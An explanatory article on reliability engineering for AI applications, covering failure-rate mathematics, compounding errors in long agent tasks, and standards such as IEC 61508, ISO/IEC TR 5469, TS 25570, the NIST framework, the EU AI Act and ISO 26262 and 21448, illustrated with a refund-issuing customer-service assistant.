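# Reliability engineering for AI applications: design standards and their limits

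## What it means for an AI application to be reliable

Reliability engineering is the discipline of building systems that do their job for a stated time under stated conditions, and of showing that they do. Engineers first developed it for electronics, aircraft and power stations, and later extended it to software. AI applications are a newer subject for the discipline. An AI application is a deployed system made up of one or more AI models and their data, software, tools, permissions and human users. Some AI applications only answer questions, while others, called AI agents, carry out tasks in many steps, calling tools and changing things outside themselves, such as files, bookings or bank balances.

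The running example is a customer-service assistant that issues refunds. It uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The assistant reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy, and then issues the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff.

### Failure, exposure and the operating envelope

A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its specification requires, or does something the specification forbids. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use observed, measured in hours, miles, requests, tasks or tool calls. Thirty wrong payouts in a month would be alarming if a shop handled a thousand requests, but a good result if it handled a million.

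Availability is the share of time in which a service responds as it should. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. *ISO 25010* summarises an international software-quality standard in which availability is one part of reliability and depends on whether a system is operational and accessible when someone needs it. An AI assistant could be available in this sense all month and still misread a company's refund policy.

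The operating envelope is the set of inputs, users, tools and surroundings within which a reliability claim holds. For the assistant, it might be English-language chat about orders under $500, with one version of the policy and one order database. Reliability inside the envelope also depends on the mix of requests. Reliability engineers describe that mix with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a system receives in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the same software can be much more or less reliable under different patterns of use. An assistant that handles ordinary returns well may do badly in January, when people send back gifts without receipts.

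According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim requires a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. A percentage means very little without all three. Suppose the shop's log for one month holds 10,000 requests, including 30 payouts that the policy forbade, 200 refusals of refunds that customers were owed, and 500 cases that the assistant handed to staff. A vendor could honestly report a failure rate of 0.3% by counting only the forbidden payouts, 2.3% by including the wrong refusals, or 7.3% by also including the handovers.

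Pan and colleagues hold that a system behaves reliably, rather than failing, when it recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and escalates the case. That seems right, but an assistant that escalated every case would then never fail, so the specification also has to limit how often it may escalate. They also hold that evidence supports a claim only for the exact configuration that was tested, so after a change of prompt, model, tool or workflow, whatever the change affects must be retested.

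### Two definitions of reliability

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines reliability in its online vocabulary, Electropedia (2015), as the "ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given interval, under given conditions". The interval can be calendar time, operating cycles or distance, as long as the units are clear. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) suggests that cycles of use may suit AI systems better than calendar time. For example, a refund assistant can pay the wrong person only when it handles a request, so requests are its natural unit.

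ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary for AI, defines reliability more loosely, as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The phrase came from outside AI. Electropedia (2020) uses the same words in an entry for the Internet of Things and credits them to ISO/IEC 27000:2018, a vocabulary for information security. The definition specifies no time interval or conditions, so nobody can use it to calculate how reliable a system is or to show that a claim of reliability is false. It does include something customers care about, which is that similar cases are treated alike.

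ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2024), an outline for a possible standard on assessing AI reliability, combines the two. It keeps the 22989 phrase for "reliability" and adds a "reliability level", which measures failure-free operation for a specified period under stated conditions. Under the outline, reliability assessment does not cover whether an output is correct, fair, safe or robust. Yet in one of its sample cases, a scheduling agent proposes overlapping meetings, and the outline classes this as a reliability failure. These positions are consistent only if somebody else has already decided what counts as a correct meeting. Reliability assessment then counts departures from that decision, so any mistake in the decision carries over into the assessment.

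### Accuracy, robustness and safety

Average accuracy is the share of test cases that a system gets right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. If approval is correct and the agent performs this way on every request, its accuracy is 60%. A second agent that always handles the same 60% of requests correctly and always fails on the rest has the same accuracy. If the airline knows which requests the second agent fails on, it can route them to staff. It cannot do this with the first agent, which may fail on any request. The measure pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, distinguishes the two agents. Over five attempts, it averages 60% for the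 second agent and about 8% for the first.

Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when its inputs or surroundings change. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as a ratio, such as accuracy on reworded requests divided by accuracy on the originals. An assistant that handles "I want a refund" but not "send my money back" lacks robustness. How much this reduces reliability depends on how many customers write that way. A poor system can still score well, since an assistant that is right 70% of the time under any wording gets a perfect score.

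Safety concerns harm, and some failures do more harm than others. Refusing a $12 refund and paying $400 to an impostor each count as one failure, but a shop would not treat them alike. An assistant can also be reliable but unsafe. If the shop's policy contains no identity check, the assistant can follow it exactly and still pay fraudsters. Conversely, an assistant that refuses every refund keeps the shop's money safe but fails most of its customers. Standards for industrial control systems therefore focus on dangerous failures and grade safety functions into safety integrity levels according to how often such failures may occur.

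Definitions of reliability vary. Rabanser and colleagues use the word as an umbrella term for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but they leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide rare catastrophes. The narrower, time-based sense has the advantage of giving a rate with a unit.

### When a constant failure rate is a fair assumption

If the failure rate λ stays constant, the probability of getting through an exposure t without any failure is

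R(t) = exp(−λt).

If an application fails at a constant rate λ, an exposure t can be divided into n small pieces, each with a failure probability of λt/n. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λt) as the pieces shrink. The mean exposure before a failure is 1/λ. If the assistant makes 2 wrong payouts per 1,000 requests, then λ is 0.002 per request and the mean is 500 requests. The chance of 100 clean requests in a row is about 82%, but the chance of 500 is exp(−1), or about 37%, so the assistant is more likely than not to make a wrong payout within 500 requests.

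Many products fail often at first, while their makers are still removing defects, then settle to a steady rate, and fail more often again as they wear out. This pattern is called the "bathtub curve". The exponential distribution describes its flat middle and is the only lifetime distribution with a constant failure rate, according to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* (Mishra, Aria and Renda, 2023) applies the curve to AI. It attributes early failures to flaws in design and training data, and the random failures of the steady period to unexpected inputs. Its counterpart to wear is data that moves away from what the model learned.

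A constant failure rate per request is therefore a reasonable assumption for an assistant whose model, prompt and policy are frozen, whose traffic is steady, and whose failures have many unrelated causes. It is a poor assumption in the weeks after launch, across a model update, or when a fault in the order database causes errors in hundreds of refunds in one afternoon. Engineers have not always checked whether the assumption holds. The National Academies' *Appendix D* traces the history of MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook for predicting failures in electronics. The handbook's 1965 edition used a single rate of 0.4 failures per million hours for all monolithic integrated circuits, and in 1973 the Air Force simplified newer failure models to follow the exponential distribution, which assumes a constant failure rate.

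### The arithmetic of long tasks

The same mathematics applies to a task with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then the probability of completing n steps is p^n. With 99% success per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). Raising that to 99% requires each step to succeed about 99.99% of the time, which means cutting the error rate per step a hundredfold.

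| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate that if each step succeeds independently with probability p, the longest task a system completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. They conclude, optimistically, that small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains in task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to test results from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, measuring task length by the time a human needs. If the failure rate per human-minute is constant, doubling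 a task's length squares the probability of success, and the tasks an agent completes 99% of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

All this assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, and that the system never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary of words with number values and asking for a running total, one word per turn. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in that test had made an error in more than half its runs. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell further. "Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, did not show this sensitivity to past mistakes.

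It is harder to establish whether failure becomes more or less likely as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after Gus Hamilton fitted more flexible curves to METR's data and found a declining rate for every model. But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the rate is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have 99.9% success per step and half have 98%. Average success is then 52% at 100 steps and 42% at 200, whereas a single constant rate would give 27% (52% squared) at 200. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the kinds of success-versus-length curves in use cannot rule out a failure rate that rises within each task. In Zhao's four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps always lowered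 accuracy on the same opening steps, so the same step can be harder in a longer task.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In one of its examples, a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. The formula p^n is best treated as a first estimate, which can be too high or too low.

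Error correction has the largest effect on whether a long task succeeds. If checks catch and repair 99 of every 100 slips, an error rate of 1% per step becomes 0.01%, and a 100-step task succeeds about 99% of the time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected errors by asking a model for the same step repeatedly until one answer led by k votes. If correct answers have probability p and a single wrong answer competes with them, the step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At p = 99%, a lead of two votes raises this to 99.99%, with roughly twice as many model calls. With a lead of three and a small model that erred about once in a thousand steps, the system solved a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports using repeated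 answers in a similar way to keep a chain of 196 dependent tool calls exact.

Both tasks have exact answers at every step, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy in advance. Voting also works only if the errors differ between attempts. If the model misreads a clause of the refund policy the same way each time, every vote goes to the wrong refund, and the shop may not get the money back once it has paid.

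### How AI differs from worn hardware and ordinary code

Unlike hardware, which fails largely because its materials age, software does not wear out. According to a definition reproduced by arc42, a software-architecture project, software is unreliable because of faults in its requirements, design or implementation, or because its context has changed. A fault causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it, so a program can contain a serious bug for years without failing. All of this applies to AI applications, but they also differ from ordinary code in ways that make the usual reliability methods less effective.

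An AI application's behaviour is learned. When a conventional refund program pays the wrong amount, a programmer can usually find the responsible lines and correct them. A language model has no such lines. Developers can retrain it or reword its instructions, but either change may unintentionally alter its answers to unrelated requests. Repeating a task is also less informative than it is with conventional software. Rabanser and colleagues switched off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, yet agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently.

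AI applications also lack a complete specification of what they should do. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) defines the intended function of generative AI as "trustworthy, factual, safe, and contextually appropriate outputs", which is too vague to test against as it stands. Rabanser and colleagues go further and argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet transfer to agents, because a correct outcome can follow from an unsafe procedure, the range of requests is open-ended, and operating conditions shift. They offer their own measurements as a substitute until the field resolves these problems. Their objection is strongest for general-purpose agents, since a shop that confines its assistant to one policy and a few tools can write down most of what counts as failure.

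The conditions in which the assistant is used also change. Customers start asking about products that did not exist when the developers tested it, and fraudsters learn which stories work. The model may also change without any action by the shop. In another sample case in the ISO/IEC outline, an application always called the newest version of a commercial language model. Newer versions generally performed better, but some stopped producing output in the form the application needed, and the application failed.

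Finally, a wrong answer can look right, whereas a broken pump stops and a crashed program leaves an error message. Rabanser and colleagues recount a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that a bereavement discount could be claimed within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this. The customer bought a full-fare ticket relying on the answer, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. The error came to light because someone lost money and complained. People who receive refunds they were not owed seldom complain, so a shop that counts only complaints will underestimate its assistant's failure rate, especially for wrong refunds.

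## General standards for the reliability and functional safety of AI

No general standard sets a maximum failure rate for a shop's refund assistant. Most standards that apply across industries list what developers must specify, document and check. IEC 61508 sets numerical limits, but they apply to complete safety functions, and it was written for conventional electronics and software.

These documents differ in how binding they are. An International Standard contains requirements, marked by the word "shall", which a company must meet only if a law or contract requires it or if the company claims to conform to the standard. A Technical Specification also contains requirements, but committees use this form when a subject is not yet mature enough for a full standard. A Technical Report contains information but no requirements. Drafts of any of these can still change.

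### IEC 61508 and its safety integrity levels

The current edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), sets requirements for systems that perform safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when there is a risk of a particular dangerous event. A boiler, for example, might have a controller that regulates the pressure and a separate shut-off that performs the safety function by cutting the burner if the pressure rises too far.

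Each safety function has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which limits how often it may fail dangerously. For a function that rarely has to act (at most once a year, in the 2010 edition), the limit is an average probability of failure per demand. For one that acts more often or works continuously, the limit is a number of dangerous failures per hour. The bands below come from a draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997), and the 2010 edition has the same lower limits of 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour.

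| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The values in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year (8,760). A shut-off that has to act once a year and fails one time in ten produces about 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. One failure in ten demands and 10⁻⁵ failures per hour are the upper limits of the two SIL 1 bands.

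Suppose a boiler's controller loses control of the pressure once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shut-off may then fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. If the owner installs an AI controller that loses control once a year, the shut-off may fail on at most 1 demand in 20,000, which is SIL 4. The AI controller therefore makes the shut-off much harder to build, even though the AI performs no safety function itself.

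IEC 61508 leaves it to industry committees, or to the developer's own risk analysis, to set the SIL that a boiler or any other product needs. The standard does set the lowest failure figure that anyone may claim for a single system, 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, based on the judgment that complex programmable systems could do no better. For a single SIL 4 system, the 1997 draft also required the developer either to demonstrate explicitly, by analysis and testing, that the system met its target, or to have extensive operating experience with the components in a similar environment and enough data on hardware failures.

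Most of the standard concerns process. Developers must analyse hazards, derive safety requirements from them, allocate the requirements to particular systems, and plan validation and maintenance before they build anything. They must also control later modifications, and people with a specified degree of independence must assess the work. In the draft of the next edition that IEC (2025) put to a vote, software development runs from a requirements specification through architecture, detailed design and code to module tests, integration tests and validation. To claim conformity, a company must show that it has met every relevant requirement.

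The process matters so much because the figures in the table cover both random and systematic failures, and engineers can calculate a rate only for the random ones. For example, they can use records of similar relays to estimate how often a relay will fail at random. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and it recurs until somebody removes the cause. IEC accepts that nobody can, in general, put a probability on systematic failures, so it lets developers treat the target figure as achieved once they have met all the standard's requirements.

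A neural network's mistakes are mostly systematic failures, since they come from its training data, design or instructions. A developer who built a safety function from a neural network could not calculate the function's safety integrity level (SIL) from component data. The SIL claim would depend on having followed the development process, which assumes that people write the software to a specification.

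The 2010 edition contains very little about AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, summarises the software part as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The relevant entry covers only AI used to correct faults. A developer may still use AI where it is "not recommended" after justifying the choice in the safety plan and agreeing it with the assessor.

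The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The final vote on Part 1, which covers general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026. IEC (2026) still listed the edition as in development on that date, so the 2010 text remained in force. Part 3, on software, had reached the final-draft stage in June, according to IEC.

The new edition sorts AI software into three technology classes. The draft scope for Part 1, which the British standards body BSI opened for comment, applies the standard to class I software, and to class II software only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III software, although a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. BSI's draft scope for Part 3 lists classes II and III after class I but does not make clear whether the standard covers them.

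The Part 1 draft also does not allow a final SIL to be assigned to only part of a safety function. A vendor could therefore sell a model for use in a SIL 2 shut-off, but calling it a "SIL 2 model" would be misleading.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469: technology classes and usage levels

The three classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). As a Technical Report, it offers guidance and no requirements. It starts from the premise that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.

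An engineer using the report begins with the technology class:

- Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. A simple linear formula with parameters that an engineer chose by hand would qualify.
- Class II is AI that existing standards cover only in part, but for which engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough.
- Class III is AI for which neither existing standards nor any known additional methods are enough.

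Parts of one component can fall into different classes. Under TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged, the ordinary C++ libraries beneath a neural network fall into class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be class II or III. A learned model can move into class I if engineers extract and verify what it has learned, but they usually cannot do this with a neural network because its parameters do not correspond to steps of human reasoning.

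The next step is to decide the usage level, which depends on what the AI does. The examples in this table use a hypothetical factory press with an emergency stop.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make automated decisions | A model watches a camera and stops the press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without automated decisions | A model reports wear in the stopping circuit to a technician |
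| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model generates the code that decides when to stop |
| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model generates the code for the wear report |
| C | Works outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A model sets the pace of work, which changes how often the stop must act |
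| D | Works outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A model plans next week's orders on a separate computer |

The boiler's AI controller would be at level C, because it changes how often the shut-off has to act.

The report then combines class and level. For class I, existing functional-safety methods apply at every level. For class II at levels A1 to C, the engineer needs a set of requirements suited to the level that combines existing methods with additional ones. For class III at those levels, according to the report, no adequate set of requirements was known when it was published in January 2024. At level D, existing methods are enough for every class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning during use.

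The language model behind the refund assistant would probably be class III if it controlled the emergency stop, since nobody can verify in advance how it will respond to every scene. TR 5469 would offer no way to justify that design. An engineer could still use the model at level D, with a conventional stop protecting the workers, as long as the model stayed isolated from that stop.

For class II, TR 5469 divides the AI's work into acquiring data, learning from it, and producing outputs. At each stage the engineer states desirable properties, links them to specific problems, chooses methods for those problems, and sets criteria for accepting the results. For the hand-detecting camera, one desirable property might be that the data covers everyone who uses the press. A specific problem would be having too few images of gloved hands or poor light, so the engineer would check how many such images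 the training set contains and require a minimum number. TR 5469 does not specify any such minimums. An overall argument has to connect the acceptance criteria to a general test of acceptable risk, such as reducing risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

It also warns against counting on a human supervisor to make up for a weak model. In its example, an automated car is driving slowly because of black ice. The driver has not noticed the ice, does not understand why the car is going so slowly, and takes over.

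The hardest judgement in the scheme is deciding where class II ends and class III begins. An AI component belongs in class II if engineers can find methods that reduce the risk enough, but TR 5469 has no numerical test for "enough". Two competent assessors could so classify the same vision model differently, and one would allow a design that the other would reject.

### The TS 22440 series

ISO/IEC is turning this guidance into a Technical Specification, TS 22440, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures. Developers are to use it alongside existing functional-safety standards. It covers the same three arrangements as TR 5469 and adds AI tools for verification. Part 3, the examples, was still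 a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

Despite its modest status, the series matters because the new IEC 61508 would rely on it for class II software, though class III software would still have no route to compliance. Developers of class II software will need Part 1 to know what to do, and will probably need the examples to see how much evidence an assessor expects.

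### Reliability assessment in TS 25570 and ISO/IEC 25059

Functional safety deals with dangerous failures. A separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 25570, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, covers estimating the rate of failures of any kind. It was a working draft on 27 May 2026, so nobody can yet claim conformity with it.

The 2024 outline from ISO/IEC plans chapters on several statistical models, most of them from the study of how software improves as developers repair it. Among them is the nonhomogeneous Poisson process, which allows the failure rate to change over time. If m(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t, the probability of no failures during a further period x is

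R(x | t) = exp(−[m(t + x) − m(t)]).

With a constant rate λ, m(t) is λt and the formula reduces to exp(−λx), the exponential rule for constant failure rates. The other models mostly differ in the shape they give m(t). Musa's basic execution time model assumes a finite number N of failures to find. After n of them, each followed by a repair, the rate has fallen from λ₀ to

λ = λ₀(1 − n/N).

The Musa–Okumoto model assumes that early repairs help most and later ones less and less:

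λ = λ₀ exp(−θn).

The choice of model can greatly affect the predicted failure rate. Suppose an assistant starts with 10 failures per 1,000 requests, N is 100 and θ is 0.01. After 50 repairs, the basic model predicts 5 failures per 1,000 requests and the Musa–Okumoto model predicts about 6. After 100 repairs, the basic model predicts no more failures, while the Musa–Okumoto model predicts 3.7 per 1,000. The outline also lists Gompertz and Weibull curves, which can describe failures that accumulate slowly, then quickly, then level off, and splines, which join short curves to fit the data more flexibly.

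These repair-based models suit ordinary code, where correcting a fault usually leaves fewer faults. Changes to a language model can cause new failures, so the failure rate may not fall with each repair. A flexible curve can describe past failures, but it is a weaker basis for predicting the next month's.

The outline's own examples show that much remains unsettled. In one, statisticians fitted these models to records from four driverless-car companies. A Gompertz curve fitted two companies best, a Weibull curve the third and the Musa–Okumoto model the fourth, so a developer cannot choose the right model in advance from the type of product alone.

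The other example, a banking rule engine, is confusing. The outline gives the probability of one hour without failure as 10⁻⁸, and reports that analysts aiming for an 85% chance of 24 hours without failure then discovered 45 further potential failures. At a constant rate, the first figure would mean about 18 failures an hour, which the engine's extensive earlier testing would almost certainly have revealed. If the figure was meant to be the probability of a failure in an hour, the engine was already far better than the 85% target. Ideally, the finished specification will replace this example.

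The outline excludes correctness and robustness from reliability assessment, but ISO/IEC 25059, a published standard that defines a quality model for AI systems, includes robustness in reliability. Under that standard, an assistant that has trouble with unusual wording is less reliable, even if few customers write that way. An assessor following the outline would count only failures that occur in actual use. Both approaches are defensible, but a vendor who advertises "reliability" should state which one applies.

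ISO/IEC 25059 does not specify how to measure either property. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a review of these standards, notes that it lists characteristics but gives no metrics. It is based on a 2011 software-quality standard that ISO/IEC replaced the year 25059 appeared, and a revision of 25059 is under way. A companion specification, TS 25058, gives guidance on evaluation but, according to the review, no concrete metrics.

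### Robustness tests, management systems and NIST's framework

ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks in more detail. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show how a network behaves over a defined range of inputs. Part 3, which covers statistical methods, was a draft for comment in December 2025. It would require developers to describe the intended domain of use, list the disturbances that the network should withstand, and set a threshold for each test before running it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) suggests several kinds of test:

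- A tester can compare performance on ordinary and disturbed data, and measure the drop.
- A tester can make one specific change, such as swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and count how often the output changes.
- A tester can estimate the probability that a small disturbance causes a violation, and compare it with a critical probability chosen beforehand.

The draft leaves every threshold to the user, who must justify it. Suppose the refund assistant is right on 92% of ordinary messages and 85% of messages with typing errors. This seven-point drop passes if the shop allowed ten points and fails if it allowed five, and either threshold could satisfy the draft. A developer may also wait until design to set a threshold, based on the system's baseline performance. This is practical because the developer may have no earlier basis for a figure, but it makes it easy to choose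 a threshold that the system will pass.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to control its AI work. Independent auditors can certify that a company meets these requirements. A certificate is evidence about how the company manages its AI, but it does not include a failure rate for any product.

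NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance. It treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation for the other qualities of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness. Validity means that objective evidence confirms the system meets the requirements of its intended use. The framework uses the time-based definition of reliability. Under the framework, organisations should demonstrate validity and reliability before deployment, document how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development, and keep monitoring the system after deployment. It does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may accept. NIST's TEVV-Athlon, a 2026 draft, is related; TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

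### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a law, so it binds companies whether or not they follow a standard. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A refund assistant would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems that achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems, for example through redundancy, backups and fail-safe plans. If a system continues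 to learn after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also protect systems against attacks such as the poisoning of training data.

The Act relies on harmonised standards to specify what "appropriate" means and sets no number itself. Once the European Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting the standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. It was still unfinished in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the standards were late.

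The postponement became law in July 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### Numerical targets and the case for process standards

The general documents differ widely in legal force, but none of them fixes a maximum failure rate for an AI component.

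| Document | Latest status | Force | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition in force; vote on new Part 1 closed November 2026 | Requirements | For whole safety functions only |
| TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Guidance | None |
| TS 22440 | Part 3 a committee draft in April 2026 | Requirements, guidance and examples | None in the scope of Part 1 |
| TS 25570 | Working draft in May 2026 | Draft methods | None in the 2024 outline |
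| ISO/IEC 25059 | Published 2023, under revision | Quality model | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft for comment in December 2025 | Draft requirements | The user sets it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Requirements for management | None |
| NIST framework | Published 2023 | Voluntary guidance | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Law | None; the provider declares accuracy |

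A committee writing for every industry has good reason not to set a single acceptable error rate, because it cannot know the consequences of a failure. An error rate of 1% might be fine for a model that sorts customer emails and intolerable for one that stops an industrial press. The right figure for the press also depends on how often people reach into it and what other protection they have. Committees for a single industry know more about such conditions, which is one reason for separate documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and the certification rules for aircraft.

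A developer could also easily meet a universal failure-rate limit on paper by defining failure narrowly. The refund assistant's failure rate was 0.3%, 2.3% or 7.3% depending on what counted as a failure, so a 1% limit would mean little without a fixed definition. Under process requirements, the developer must document that definition, the operating envelope and the hazards, so that an assessor can dispute them. Testing alone also cannot show in any practical time that a system meets a limit for very rare failures, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

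The main objection is that a company can complete every step and still release a poor system. For conventional software, IEC 61508 answers this objection with industrial experience. Its requirements came from practices that had worked, and on that basis it lets a developer who follows them treat the target as achieved. TR 5469 and the TS 22440 drafts can reuse the structure of this process, but nobody has comparable experience with neural networks in safety functions. For now, a SIL claim for a function that depends on a neural network therefore deserves more doubt than the same claim for conventional code.

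For applications outside functional safety, a sensible compromise is to follow a process standard and publish the numbers it does not specify. A shop choosing between two AI refund assistants learns little about wrong payouts from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would learn more from a vendor that disclosed what it counted as a failure, what threshold it set before testing, and how the assistant performed on requests like the shop's own.

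## Standards for AI in cars, aircraft and medical devices

The car, aviation and medical-device industries had detailed safety rules long before they used machine learning, and each is adapting those rules to learned components differently. Carmakers have supplemented two existing standards with a document about AI components. Aviation authorities are replacing part of the process for developing software. The US medical regulator has mostly kept its process but changed how it approves updates.

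### Cars: faults, weak functions and AI components

Suppose a car uses a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians and brake for them automatically. At dusk, the network misses a man in a dark coat who is crossing the road, and the car does not brake. The standard that applies depends on why the network missed him.

ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronic systems. For example, a memory error could corrupt some of a detection network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or a software bug could lose the detector's message to the brakes. Engineers following the standard look for such faults in advance and rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in the relevant situation, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity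 level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development process. Engineers might guard against memory errors by choosing memory that corrects itself, and against lost messages by adding a timer that alerts the driver when the detector stops responding.

For level D, ISO 26262 suggests a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour that would violate a safety goal. The target does not limit how often a neural network running on fault-free hardware fails to detect a pedestrian.

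ISO 21448 deals with harm that occurs even though every part works as designed. For example, a car's camera might deliver a normal image at dusk, but the neural network misses a pedestrian because a dark coat against a dark road gives too little contrast. The standard calls this weakness a functional insufficiency, and it calls the dusk and the coat triggering conditions. Engineers have to identify such conditions, test the car in them, and look for dangerous ones that nobody has thought of yet. For the dusk problem, they could add an infrared camera, make the car drive more slowly in poor light, or restrict the feature to daylight.

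An insufficiency can be fatal, as in 2018, when an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies both standards to the AI component itself, adapting ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 for its insufficiencies. It also provides a causal model of insufficiencies, which engineers use to derive safety requirements for the component. Hazard analysis stays with the team responsible for the whole vehicle. For example, that team decides that the car must brake for pedestrians at dusk, and the AI team works out what the detector must do to allow this.

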